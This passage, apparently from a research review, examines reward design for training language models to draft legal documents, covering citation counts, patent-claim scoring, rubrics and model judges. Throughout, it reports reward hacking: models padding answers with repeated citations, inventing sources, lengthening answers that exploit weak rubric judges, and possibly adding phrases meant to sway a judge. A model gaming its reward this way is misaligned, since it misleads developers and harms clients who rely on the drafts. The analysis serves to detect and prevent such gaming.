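The model had learned to repeat itself. If an answer cites one real statute and one invented statute, 50% of its citations are genuine. Citing the real statute nine times raises that to 90% without removing the invented one. The plain count of verified citations that Sahoo and Shenk propose would reward this repetition even more directly. Counting each statute once would stop it, but the model could still earn points for citing real statutes that are irrelevant to the question.

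Training rewarded the model for correct results throughout this experiment. Its legal score did not fall, so these rewards may have prevented a collapse like the one in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, but the model still padded its answers.

Fabricated citations are also common in models that were not trained on an explicit count. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to a range of open models, some trained only to predict text and others trained further to be helpful. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with the further training. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. These results are consistent with ordinary training rewarding the appearance of support. But a model that has learned to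 follow instructions might also invent sources because the user asked for some, and Naboulsi did not test which explanation was right by changing the reward during training.

Hu and colleagues had more success by switching the citation reward off. Their program tests the model at regular intervals on separate questions with known answers. When the best score stops improving, the program drops the citation reward and returns the model to its best saved version. The resulting model made 4.27 citations per answer and scored 0.681 for applying the right provisions. The gain over 0.669 is small, but the model made only about a third as many citations. In effect, they used a rough proxy for as long as it helped, as the defender of light training recommends. They could tell when to stop because they had a separate measure of legal accuracy.

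## Rewards for correct structure and conventional style

A developer who stops counting uses of "wherein" can still argue for rewarding form. In the worst failures so far, each extra marker of this kind raised the score. A better rule could give credit for a complete, properly connected document and no credit for repetition. In some legal documents, such a rule would detect legally significant defects.

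### When a defect of form is a legal defect

Patent claims are the best example. *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,215 reasons that USPTO examiners gave for rejecting claims as indefinite in applications about language processing. Lack of antecedent basis accounted for 36% of them. The share is approximate because a language model sorted the reasons into categories and got only 19 of 27 right in a manual check. Even so, a program that checked that each "the lever" had an earlier "a lever" would catch one of the most common faults examiners find.

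The way claims refer to one another also has legal effect. A dependent claim includes every limitation of its parent, the claim it refers to. Bloomberg Law's *A Patent Law Chicken and Egg Problem* explains that when a dependent claim adds a limitation, the parent is presumed not to require it. If claim 2 adds a spring to the valve of claim 1, claim 1 is presumed to cover valves without springs too.

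But formal features predict an examiner's decision poorly. Knappich and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as claim length, readability and trigger words. Given one rejected and one accepted claim, it ranked them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining a similar model with a language model that could search the patent's description raised this only to 60%, though newer language models might do better. Accepted claims tended to score as harder to read on readability formulas, perhaps because removing an ambiguity usually takes extra words.

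### Ceilings and targets

A ceiling stops awarding points once a text has enough of a marker, while a target also deducts points for having too many. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025) tested ceilings on a small general-purpose assistant, which they trained with PPO against a reward model. A second language model compared the trained assistant's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the raw reward, the trained assistant won 0.1% of the comparisons, after an adjustment for length. With the reward passed through an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, it won 70.8%.

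This curve, if centred on two uses of "wherein", would give 0.50 points for two, 0.73 for three and almost exactly 1 for anything above ten, so an eleventh use would add practically nothing.

Fu and colleagues also tried clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average, but the assistant trained this way won none of its comparisons. A likely reason is that the ceiling rose along with the average. The S-shaped curve helped less with GRPO, and Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no value function for large rewards to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO can give small differences near the top of the curve as much weight as large ones, as it did with the counts of "shall". A fixed ceiling avoids this because all texts that reach it get the same reward.

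Ceilings also do not check what the marker means, and a cap on Lee's limiting terms would have had the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reducing training pressure does not fix an unreliable reward.

### A reward for well-formed claim sets

In *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026) built a more careful reward for a system called SPG. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to write a patent's full set of claims from its description. They used granted US patents filed in 2017, with 8,244 for training and 1,311 for testing.

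In Stage I, the model learned to imitate real claims, with tags marking where each one began and ended. It also learned to choose each dependent claim's parent, using a component called a pointer that Yoo and colleagues trained on the correct answers. Stage II used a score with a maximum of 4.5 points:

| Part | Maximum | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Claim count | 1.5 | A number of claims close to the real patent's |
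| Structure | 1.0 | A phrase such as "comprising:" in claim 1 (0.4), the share of claims with a semicolon (up to 0.3), and the share of later claims that refer to another claim (up to 0.3) |
| Antecedent consistency | 1.0 | The share of "the X" and "said X" references with an earlier "a X" or "an X" |
| Length | 0.5 | A word count close to the real patent's |
| Word overlap | 0.5 | The share of the real claims' vocabulary that the text uses |

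Three of the five parts compare the text with claims that an examiner has allowed, so they set targets or ceilings. None gives unlimited points for repetition. The rules are still crude. "Comprising:" and "consisting of:" both earn the full 0.4, and Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not check which phrase is legally appropriate. A claim set with no "the X" or "said X" scores 0 for antecedent consistency, even though it has no antecedent errors.

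For up to 2,000 training patents, the Stage I model wrote two claim sets, one with low randomness and one with high. A program scored them and formed up to three pairs per patent: the real claims against the worse attempt, the better attempt against the worse, and the real claims against the better attempt. It kept only pairs whose scores differed enough, which left 5,417. Yoo and colleagues then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without scoring new texts during training. Because the better text was often the real claims, training favoured granted claims over whatever text would score highest, which probably helped SPG avoid the endless "wherein" of Lee's experiments.

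Each pair also had a weight that depended on how bad its worse text was:

weight = 1 − score/4.5.

A text scoring 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one scoring 3.6 gets 0.2. The weights are meant to stop a missing semicolon from counting as much as a missing group of claims. With equal weights, only 31.6% of the trained model's outputs were complete claim sets, compared with 84.2% for SPG. Equal weights reached 71.4% when the updates were scaled down to match SPG's, so most of the improvement came from smaller updates. The weights reflect only how serious the formal errors are, so a perfectly formed claim set that protects the wrong invention could still score about 4 and get a weight close to 0.1.

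### What the structural scores show

| Version of the model | Structure | Antecedent consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain claims | 0.684 | 0.292 |
| Trained on claims with tags | 0.953 | 0.391 |
| Stage I | 0.957 | 0.346 |
| Stage I, then equally weighted pairs | 0.633 | 0.153 |
| Full SPG | 0.827 | 0.478 |

Antecedent consistency rose from 0.292 to 0.478, but about half of that gain came from tags alone, before any reward was applied. The reward included this measure, so some improvement was to be expected.

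Real patents also score poorly on antecedent consistency. When Yoo and colleagues scored granted claims against themselves, the total was 85.49% of the maximum, or about 3.85 points. Claim count, length and overlap must have contributed their full 2.5 points, and structure contributed 0.926. That leaves about 0.42 for antecedent consistency, less than SPG's score. Yoo and colleagues explain that drafters often refer to parts that the claims never formally introduced. Examiners allowed these claims, so many of the references the program marks as faulty are probably harmless.

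The structure score fell from 0.957 to 0.827 between the two stages. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to longer, more varied claims, which contain fewer markers for their length. But by their definition, the score depends on whether each claim contains a marker, regardless of length. Some claims must have lost a semicolon, a reference to another claim or the opening phrase. A lost semicolon rarely matters, but a dependent claim that no longer refers to its parent may lose the parent's limitations. Yoo and colleagues do not report which markers the claims lost.

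SPG's pointer chose the correct parent for 79.0% of dependent claims. Accuracy was 92.5% for claims that depend directly on an independent claim, but only 52.4% for claims four steps away from one. The Stage II reward did not include parent links, so the model could not have gained this accuracy by gaming the reward. The other models have no pointer, so they have no comparable figure. The parent named in a claim's text matched the pointer's choice only 78.7% of the time. An examiner reads the text, so if the pointer chose claim 3 and the text refers to claim 1, the claim depends on claim 1.

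### Ratings by patent practitioners

A patent attorney with eight years' experience and a researcher with a doctorate in patent law rated claim sets for 200 of the test patents. They read each patent's description first and did not know which model had written the claims. They rated structure and substance separately, each from 1 to 5. The substance rating covered how well the claims captured the invention and whether their scope was appropriate.

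| Model | Structure | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.14 | 2.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.43 | 3.58 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on plain claims | 3.62 | 3.41 |
| Full SPG | 4.21 | 3.89 |

The experts' ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, and they favour rewarding form. SPG's claims improved in substance as well as structure, and the two experts agreed fairly well. But the experts did not rate the Stage I model, so their ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the tags and the pointer. Yoo and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

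The structure ratings also suggest that the antecedent check misses valid references. In the experts' guidelines, a 4 means that nearly all antecedents are correct. SPG averaged 4.21, although the check could match fewer than half of SPG's references.

The experts were not asked to search the prior art, so a claim set could get a 5 for substance by describing the invention accurately, even if someone had already published the same invention.

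### Whether SPG's "scope" term measures scope

Stage I training also included a penalty that Yoo and colleagues call scope regularisation. For each dependent claim, the program averages the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, and measures the distance to the average for its parent claim. It penalises any distance beyond a limit, which is 4.25 for a claim one step below an independent claim and shrinks by 15% with each further step.

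The term measures how similar the model's representations of a dependent claim and its parent are, using the distance between them, which may help keep the dependent claim on the same subject. In law, a dependent claim is narrower than its parent, but the distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which claim is narrower. An exact copy of the parent would have a distance near zero even though it adds no limitation.

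Adding the term on its own barely changed antecedent consistency, which went from 0.391 to 0.390. Yoo and colleagues suggest that without the pointer, the model writes too few dependent claims for the term to act on. That explanation is doubtful, because Stage I trains on real claim sets, which contain plenty of dependent claims. They did not test the pointer without the scope term, so any benefit from combining the two is unknown.

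### Matching the style of real judgments

The style reward that Cai and colleagues built for Chinese legal text has targets for all of its features. It compares a text with 1,000 real court judgments on five features:

- how often it uses each legal term;
- how often it uses each subjective word;
- the proportion of conjunctions;
- the average and spread of sentence lengths;
- the share of its phrases of three to six words that are common in real judgments.

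For each feature, the program measures the text's distance from the reference judgments and divides it by the average distance for real judgments. It then averages the five results and negates the average. For example, conjunctions make up 1.91% of the words in the reference judgments, and real judgments typically differ from this by 1.16 percentage points. A text with about 4.2% conjunctions is twice as far away as usual, so it scores −2 on that feature.

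Real judgments score about −1 on average, while a text that matched every reference value exactly would get the highest score, 0. Such a text would be more typical than almost any real judgment. The measure for legal terms also does not account for the subject of the case. It heavily penalises a text for leaving out terms that are common in the reference judgments, so a judgment about a car accident could lose points for not mentioning loans.

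In *CLASE*, Ma, Ye and Xie (2026) created 1,000 pairs of texts by having one model rewrite part of a real judgment in everyday language and another turn it back into legal language. The original and the model's version should therefore have the same content. The reward scored the original higher in 79% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and a reward model trained on the reward's rankings reached 81.75%. The 79% measures how well the reward recognises authentic style, not how well it distinguishes a correct judgment from a wrong one.

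Measuring features works well for judging style alone. Ma and colleagues compared automatic scores with two legal experts' style ratings of 200 documents. A feature-based score had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a large language model acting as judge. Combining features with a model judge that had examples to consult raised the correlation to 0.83. Ma and colleagues still warn against training on the features alone, because a model might learn to improve its feature scores without writing better. For example, legal professionals in Chinese courts had complained that models left out phrases such as "reasonable and lawful", but a model can easily add that phrase to an unlawful decision.

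Cai and colleagues used the trained reward model, rather than the formula itself, for reinforcement learning. They tested the results on a ten-point style scale from Ma and colleagues.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Style score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.08 |
| Imitation of high-scoring answers | 7.32 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on word overlap with a reference text | 8.43 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the style reward model | 8.54 |

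Most of the gain came from imitation. The style reward then added 1.22 points, only slightly more than simple word overlap did. Half of the test score also comes from comparing text features with those of real judgments, much as the reward does.

Cai and colleagues trained the style model separately from their models for legal content and did not report whether its answers were legally correct. The style formula does little to prevent errors. For example, if a judgment orders the defendant to pay the plaintiff, swapping "defendant" and "plaintiff" reverses the result. The sentence keeps the same length, legal terms and conjunctions, so at most the measure of common phrases would change.

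### Four checks on one claim set

Take again the made-up valve that differs from known ones only in having a silicone seal instead of a rubber one. The inventor's lawyer writes two claims:

1. "A valve comprising: a body; a stem; and a seal, wherein the seal is made of silicone."
2. "The valve of claim 1, further comprising a spring that closes the valve."

Four programs score the claims. One counts "wherein". Another checks for an opening phrase such as "comprising:" and whether claim 2 refers to claim 1. A third checks whether every "the X" was introduced earlier. The last measures how closely the wording resembles typical granted claims, as Cai and colleagues do for judgments. The table gives the likely result of five changes to the text.

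| Change | Legal result | Count | Presence | References | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "wherein the stem is a stem" five times | Same scope | Rises by 5 | Same | Same | Worse |
| Delete "of claim 1" | Claim 2 may no longer require silicone | Same | Fails | Same | Almost the same |
| Change "closes the valve" to "moves the lever" | Claim 2 is probably indefinite | Same | Same | Fails | Almost the same |
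| Change "comprising:" to "consisting of:" | Rivals can avoid claim 1 by adding a spring | Same | Same | Same | Almost the same |
| Change "silicone" to "rubber" | Claim 1 covers the known valve | Same | Same | Same | Almost the same |

The presence and reference checks each find a real defect, and the comparison with typical wording discourages padding. A developer has good reason to use all three, but a model can satisfy each of them without fixing the claim. It can pass the presence check by adding an empty "wherein" clause, and the reference check by replacing "the" with "a". Claim 1 would then require "a seal, wherein a seal is made of silicone", which arguably covers a valve whose main seal is rubber if it has a silicone seal somewhere else. The comparison with typical wording doesn't prevent this either, because a claim to the known rubber valve can be as typical as any other.

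None of the four checks detects the last two changes. Changing claim 1 to "consisting of:" also makes claim 2 defective, because under the USPTO manual a claim that depends on a "consisting of" claim cannot add a part. A fifth program could find that conflict, since both phrases are in the text. A model could resolve it by restoring "comprising:" or by deleting claim 2, and the better choice depends on the prior art. Under WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, which cover international patent applications, an open claim to A, B and C is not new if an earlier product had A, B, C and D. If an old catalogue shows a valve with a body, a stem, a silicone seal and a filter, the "comprising:" claim fails, while the "consisting of:" claim may survive. Without that catalogue, "comprising:" gives the inventor much better protection.

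## Grading legal effect with rubrics and model judges

A model judge can use information that the four programs did not, such as the old catalogue that may make "consisting of:" the better choice for the valve claim. But the developer has to give the judge the right question and documents. The judge must also answer correctly thousands of times, while training makes the drafting model better at producing whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

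### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers usually split the question into a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, and a model judge decided whether each answer met each one. The reward was

r(x,y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where c is 1 if the judge accepts that criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

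Suppose a model drafts terms for a company that repairs boilers. The rubric has three criteria: the terms contain a cap on the company's liability (essential), state the cap as an amount (important) and explain how to complain (optional). A draft that meets only the first two criteria scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. Repeating the cap does not raise the score, which already makes this reward better than a word count.

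The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by doctors, the model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings given without a rubric. Some of that gain could come from practice at satisfying rubrics, but the model trained on science questions also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice test, which had no rubric.

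Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic rubric, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. A language model wrote the question-specific rubrics, which worked better when it could see a reference answer. Lawyers can also write rubrics, but the work is slow. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 legal experts to build *PLAWBENCH*, a test of 850 Chinese legal problems with about 12,500 rubric items, and each problem took three hours on average. At that rate, the 476 questions in Sahoo and Shenk's training run would take about 1,400 hours, though the same rubric can score any number of drafts.

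### "Contains a cap" and "the cap holds"

The boiler company's terms include the sentence "Our total liability is limited to £500." Its effect under English law depends on who is claiming and for what.

| Claim against the company | Contains a cap? | Does the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A homeowner wants back the £2,000 she paid for careless work | Yes | No, a consumer statute protects her right to recover the price |
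| A housing company that signed the standard terms claims £2,000 for a flooded office | Yes | Only if the cap was reasonable |
| A customer claims for an injury caused by the company's negligence | Yes | No |

The criterion "contains a liability cap" gets the same answer in every row. A judge can answer it from the text alone, so it is a more flexible version of the presence checks a program could run. The criterion "the cap holds for this customer under this law" comes much closer to testing legal effect. For that, the judge needs information on who the customer is, what they paid and which law governs. For the housing company, it also helps to include whether the boiler company could have insured against the loss. If the prompt just says "draft terms for our customers", the judge has to guess these facts.

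A lawyer can sometimes do the legal work in advance by writing a narrower criterion that a model judge could check quite reliably, such as "the cap lets a consumer recover at least the price paid". But the criterion is right only for the customers and the law the lawyer had in mind. If it were also used to grade contracts with businesses, the model would learn to give up protection that the boiler company might have kept.

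### What training does to a judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished rubric reward failures where the judge misapplies the rubric from those where the rubric omits something important. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

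To track the judge's errors, they took the criteria it newly accepted as training went on and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
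| New credit the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end of training about two-thirds of the new credit it gave in medicine was wrong by the panel's standard. The reward it gave kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models two and four times as large.

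The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often, and each has a legal counterpart. They accepted answers that met only half of a double requirement, as a judge might accept a clause that caps liability when the rubric also requires an exception for fraud. They gave credit for things an answer only implied. They also accepted text that was merely on roughly the right topic, as a judge might accept any mention of personal data as a data protection clause. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

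Checking a judge against a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model being trained writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of it. With the weak judge, the peak would have been a signal to stop in mid-training, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Since the measure follows success on the rubric, it probably can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

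### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

The runs with the stronger judge exposed such a fault. The panel compared answers from the trained medical model with those from the original model, and also rated five qualities on a seven-point scale. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
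|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers containing more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to accuracy or to things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer mentions, but not every way an answer might mislead.

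Some of the preference for the original model may reflect a bias against long answers, though that wouldn't explain the fall in factual correctness. The panel could also miss the same problems as the judges, since all are language models. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test whether changing the rubric's balance would fix the problem.

None of this was legal drafting, but a contract rubric could easily have the same imbalance. A lawyer can quickly list the clauses a supply agreement needs, but will find it harder to foresee that the model will add a notice requirement that makes the client lose its claim if a letter arrives a day late. Unlike extra text in a medical answer, which wastes the reader's time or misinforms them, extra text in a contract can create duties.

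### Credit that depends on another criterion

Even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, the total can be wrong. Suppose a boiler contract gets almost no credit for "the cap holds" but nearly full credit for "the amount of the cap is clear". A weighted sum still rewards the model for clearly stating the amount of a cap that doesn't work. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this *false credit propagation*, which happens when a criterion raises or lowers the reward even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing.

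Their repair, GEAR, uses a map of which criteria depend on which, prepared before training. When a criterion depends on one condition, GEAR replaces its score p with

q = p × [s + (1 − s)λ],

where s is the score for the condition and λ is the share of credit that survives if the condition fails. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. They set it at 0 where the criterion applies only if the condition holds, such as a penalty for leaving out a consumer notice when the customer is a consumer. If there are several conditions, the factors multiply.

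Suppose that in the boiler contract, "the cap holds" scores 0.1 and "the amount is clear" scores 0.9, with equal weights, and that the second depends strongly on the first. The plain average is 0.5. GEAR cuts the second score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252, so the average falls to about 0.18.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with three ways of combining the scores. PLawBench was one of their tests.

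| How the scores were combined | Qwen2.5-7B on PLawBench | Llama-3.1-8B on PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| No credit at all if the condition fails | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| GEAR | 75.2 | 76.9 |

Cutting off all credit did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one mistake about the condition then removes credit the text deserved. In 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR removed most of the false credit and kept about 65% of the deserved credit, while cutting off all credit kept 23%.

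A developer can get part of the benefit by rewriting the rubric. Lv and colleagues wrote the condition into each dependent criterion, for instance "states the amount of a cap that holds", and used a plain sum. The average over three tests and both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, about half of GEAR's improvement.

The PLawBench scores need some caution. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5, a far more capable model, it scored only 67.8 overall. The two teams may have used different questions or marked them differently. Training on rubrics may also have taught the small models to score well on a rubric faster than it taught them law. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the plain sum in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But Lv and colleagues asked them to judge how well the answers fitted the rubric, not to check the law as experts.

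GEAR also cannot add a missing criterion. If nobody wrote "the cap holds", the criterion for a clear amount has nothing to depend on. GEAR also doesn't handle alternatives, which are common in law. For example, a warranty disclaimer usually needs the word "merchantability" or a phrase such as "as is", but it doesn't need both. If the map treated both as conditions, GEAR would take credit away from a clause that properly used one of them.

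### A study of clauses drafted by AI

Rubrics are also useful for testing trained models. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small, inexpensive models draft 22 types of clause, including indemnities, privacy terms and liability caps. Each prompt targeted one of 34 failure modes, such as a missing exception or an assumption about the wrong jurisdiction, in a contract with a business, a consumer or a government.

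Three other model runs then marked each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in litigation) on nine aspects, including legal soundness, risk allocation and formal drafting quality. Narayanan and Singh took the worst of the nine marks as the result:

R = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉).

If a clause gets eight 1s, plus a 4 for an unlawful liability waiver, its average is 1.33, which looks excellent. The maximum score, 4, is much closer to what a client would want to know.

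| Risk level | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ready to use | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2, generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3, ambiguous or risky | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4, problematic or possibly unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5, highly dangerous | 7 | under 0.1% |

About 59% of the clauses were at level 3 or 4. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with only 12.8% of its clauses at level 4 or 5, compared with 25% to 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Consumer contracts were the riskiest. The models were relatively good at formal drafting and internal consistency, and weaker on regulatory compliance and risk allocation. Under one clause, the provider would "not be liable for any damages under any circumstances". The clause is grammatical and sounds like a lawyer wrote it, but many courts would refuse to enforce it in full.

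The pattern is believable, but the 59% is less reliable than it looks. Models graded the outputs, and people reviewed only about 10% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both tested and used as a judge, though it came last, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. The three judges ranked one another's assessments and the top-ranked one became the official score, so each score came from a single model. Narayanan and Singh also did not tie the study to one jurisdiction, so "possibly unenforceable" often can't mean more than "unenforceable in some places". They report 8,956 scored clauses, but the table adds up to 8,869, a difference that would hardly change the percentages.

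Taking the maximum probably also inflates the risk. If a judge wrongly gave a 4 on each aspect 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, 37% of good clauses would get a 4 overall. Real errors tend to occur together, so the effect would be smaller.

The rule would also need changing before anyone used it as a training reward. A draft with one serious defect gets the same mark as a draft with five, so fixing four of the five doesn't improve the mark. Under GRPO, if every draft in a group scores 4, the model learns nothing from that group. A developer could keep the maximum as a final test and train on a more gradual score.

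### How closely judges match lawyers

For PLawBench, Shi and colleagues had three legal experts mark a sample of answers and compared their marks with those of three model judges. In the drafting tasks, the model had to turn a client's muddled story, with irrelevant details and unreasonable demands, into a court document.

| Judge | Correlation with experts, drafting | Case analysis | Consultation |
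|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.710 | 0.814 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.749 | 0.614 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.715 | 0.809 | 0.861 |

A correlation of 0.75 is respectable, especially since lawyers disagree with one another, but it leaves almost half of the variation in the experts' marks unexplained. No judge was best at everything, so a developer would have to check the judge on the kind of document the model will draft. The drafting figures may also rest on few problems, because PLawBench has only 40 drafting tasks and the experts marked a sample that started at 10% of the questions in each area.

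The rubrics found errors that matter in law. Several models drafted lawsuits for clients who had no right to sue, or chose the wrong court, because the client had asked them to. Many of these drafts would have passed a check of their form.

Results vary much more for patent claims. In *PatentScore*, Yoo, Xu and Cao (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 400 first claims on points such as structure, punctuation, antecedent basis and ambiguity. The combined score had a correlation of 0.819 with the average rating of three experts. They used the same expert ratings to set the weights, which could have inflated the correlation, but equal weights gave 0.818. Only one of the three experts was a lawyer, which is a better reason for caution. Removing the punctuation score also lowered the correlation slightly more than removing the score for ambiguous scope, which suggests that the experts were rating a claim's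 general polish at least as much as its legal scope. PatentScore doesn't compare claims with the prior art.

*Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims* (Jiang, Scherz and Goetz, 2025) introduces a harder test, Patent-CE. Patent experts compared two generated sets of claims for the same invention and decided which was better, or that they were equally good. On overall quality, GPT-4's judgments correlated with the experts' at only 0.310, lower than a simple count of words shared with the real claims (0.369). A small model trained on the experts' choices reached 0.602, but its answer matched theirs only 56.5% of the time.

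GPT-4 is old, and the two studies used different experts and instructions. Still, I expect Patent-CE to be the better guide to training, because reinforcement learning also compares several texts written for the same prompt. Telling a good claim to a pump from a bad claim to a telephone is easier than choosing between two decent claims to the same pump. Both the GPT-4 judge and the small model also needed the real claims for comparison, which nobody has for a new invention.

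A checker's score on invented errors can also overstate how well it catches real ones. *Adaptive Cost-Efficient Evaluation for Reliable Patent Claim Generation* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2026) describes a checker called ACE, in which a small, fast model handles the easy claims and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. When tested on granted claims into which language models had inserted mistakes, ACE scored about 95% on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. But it caught 66.2% of 204 claims that USPTO examiners had rejected as indefinite.

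More than half of the 69 misses involved references that ran through several claims. Another 17 could be caught only by reading the patent's description, which ACE does not do, and 14 depended on the examiner's judgment. The second test included only rejected claims, so it could not measure false alarms, and a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. ACE also checks only whether claims are clear and properly constructed, so it would pass a clear claim to the known rubber-sealed valve.

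### A judge that sees the prior art

Tree-of-Claims tackles that last problem. Yu, Liang and Hu (2025), in *ToC*, gave one model the role of examiner and another the role of editor. The examiner compares each element of a claim with earlier documents and marks it as disclosed, partly disclosed or not disclosed, quoting the passage it relies on. The editor then proposes a change, such as adding a limitation or merging two elements. A search program tries many sequences of changes and keeps the ones with the highest reward:

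R = 1.0 × coverage − 0.5 × narrowing + 1.5 × novelty + 0.8 × consistency − 0.3 × uncertainty.

Coverage rises when a disclosed element becomes undisclosed, and narrowing measures how much protection the claim loses. The reward guides the search without retraining either model, but a developer could use a similar formula for training. Unlike SPG's rule score, this reward can score the same claim differently depending on the prior art. If the examiner reads the catalogue with the silicone seal, "wherein the seal is made of silicone" should no longer count as new.

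With GPT-4o, Tree-of-Claims scored 0.701 overall, compared with 0.647 when GPT-4o revised the claims from a plain instruction. Tree-of-Claims also narrowed the claims slightly less. But the overall score combines the same five terms that the search was designed to raise, so it was likely to rise whether or not the claims improved legally.

The weights also reflect a legal choice. A change that adds 0.2 to novelty and 0.5 to narrowing gains 0.30 for the first and loses 0.25 for the second, so the search would accept it based on those two terms alone. That tradeoff might suit an applicant who needs a patent quickly but not one who needs to stop a competitor. The editor's instructions also supply the original claim and the examiner's findings but not the patent's description, so the editor may add a feature that the inventor never described. Patent offices do not allow applicants to add new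 matter after filing.

### When rewording the question changes the answer

A model judge that decides whether a liability cap is enforceable is interpreting the law. Its answer should change if the customer is a housing company instead of a homeowner, but rephrasing the question should not affect it.

The ACE experiments include a case where the second requirement failed. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, correctly classified 70% of claims as valid or defective when given only instructions. Adding one valid and one defective claim to the prompt as worked examples lowered its accuracy to 60%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers think the long examples distracted the model from the claim it was assessing. After training on labelled claims, the same model got about 95% right, so the instability was not permanent, at least for errors like those in its training data.

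PatentScore averages ten ratings of each claim, which evens out random variation, but if the prompt's wording biases the judge, all ten ratings will share that bias. Narayanan and Singh included stability under changed prompts among their nine aspects, and it received one of the lowest scores. That score is closer to a guess than a measurement, because the judges read a single clause without seeing what the model would have written for a reworded prompt.

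Instability is a particular problem in a training reward because the draft is part of the judge's prompt. A drafting model could learn to add "The parties agree that this cap is fair, reasonable and enforceable". That sentence would not help the boiler company against the homeowner, but it might raise the score from a model judge that is sensitive to wording. Training would then reward the sentence even if nobody intended the model to learn it.

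Newer models are much better at legal work. On PLawBench's drafting tasks, GPT-4o (2024) earned 17.9% of the available marks and GPT-5 (2025) earned 68.5%. Newer models are also better judges. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the panel on about 93% of criteria, compared with 76% to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. The frontier models of late 2026 are stronger still, so the failures of GPT-4 and Llama 3 are weak evidence about them. But high scores on legal tasks do not measure stability, and a better judge still can't use facts that are missing from the prompt. A developer can easily test for both problems by asking the judge about the £500 cap in ten different wordings, then changing only the customer.

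## Translating legal text into logic and testing it on facts

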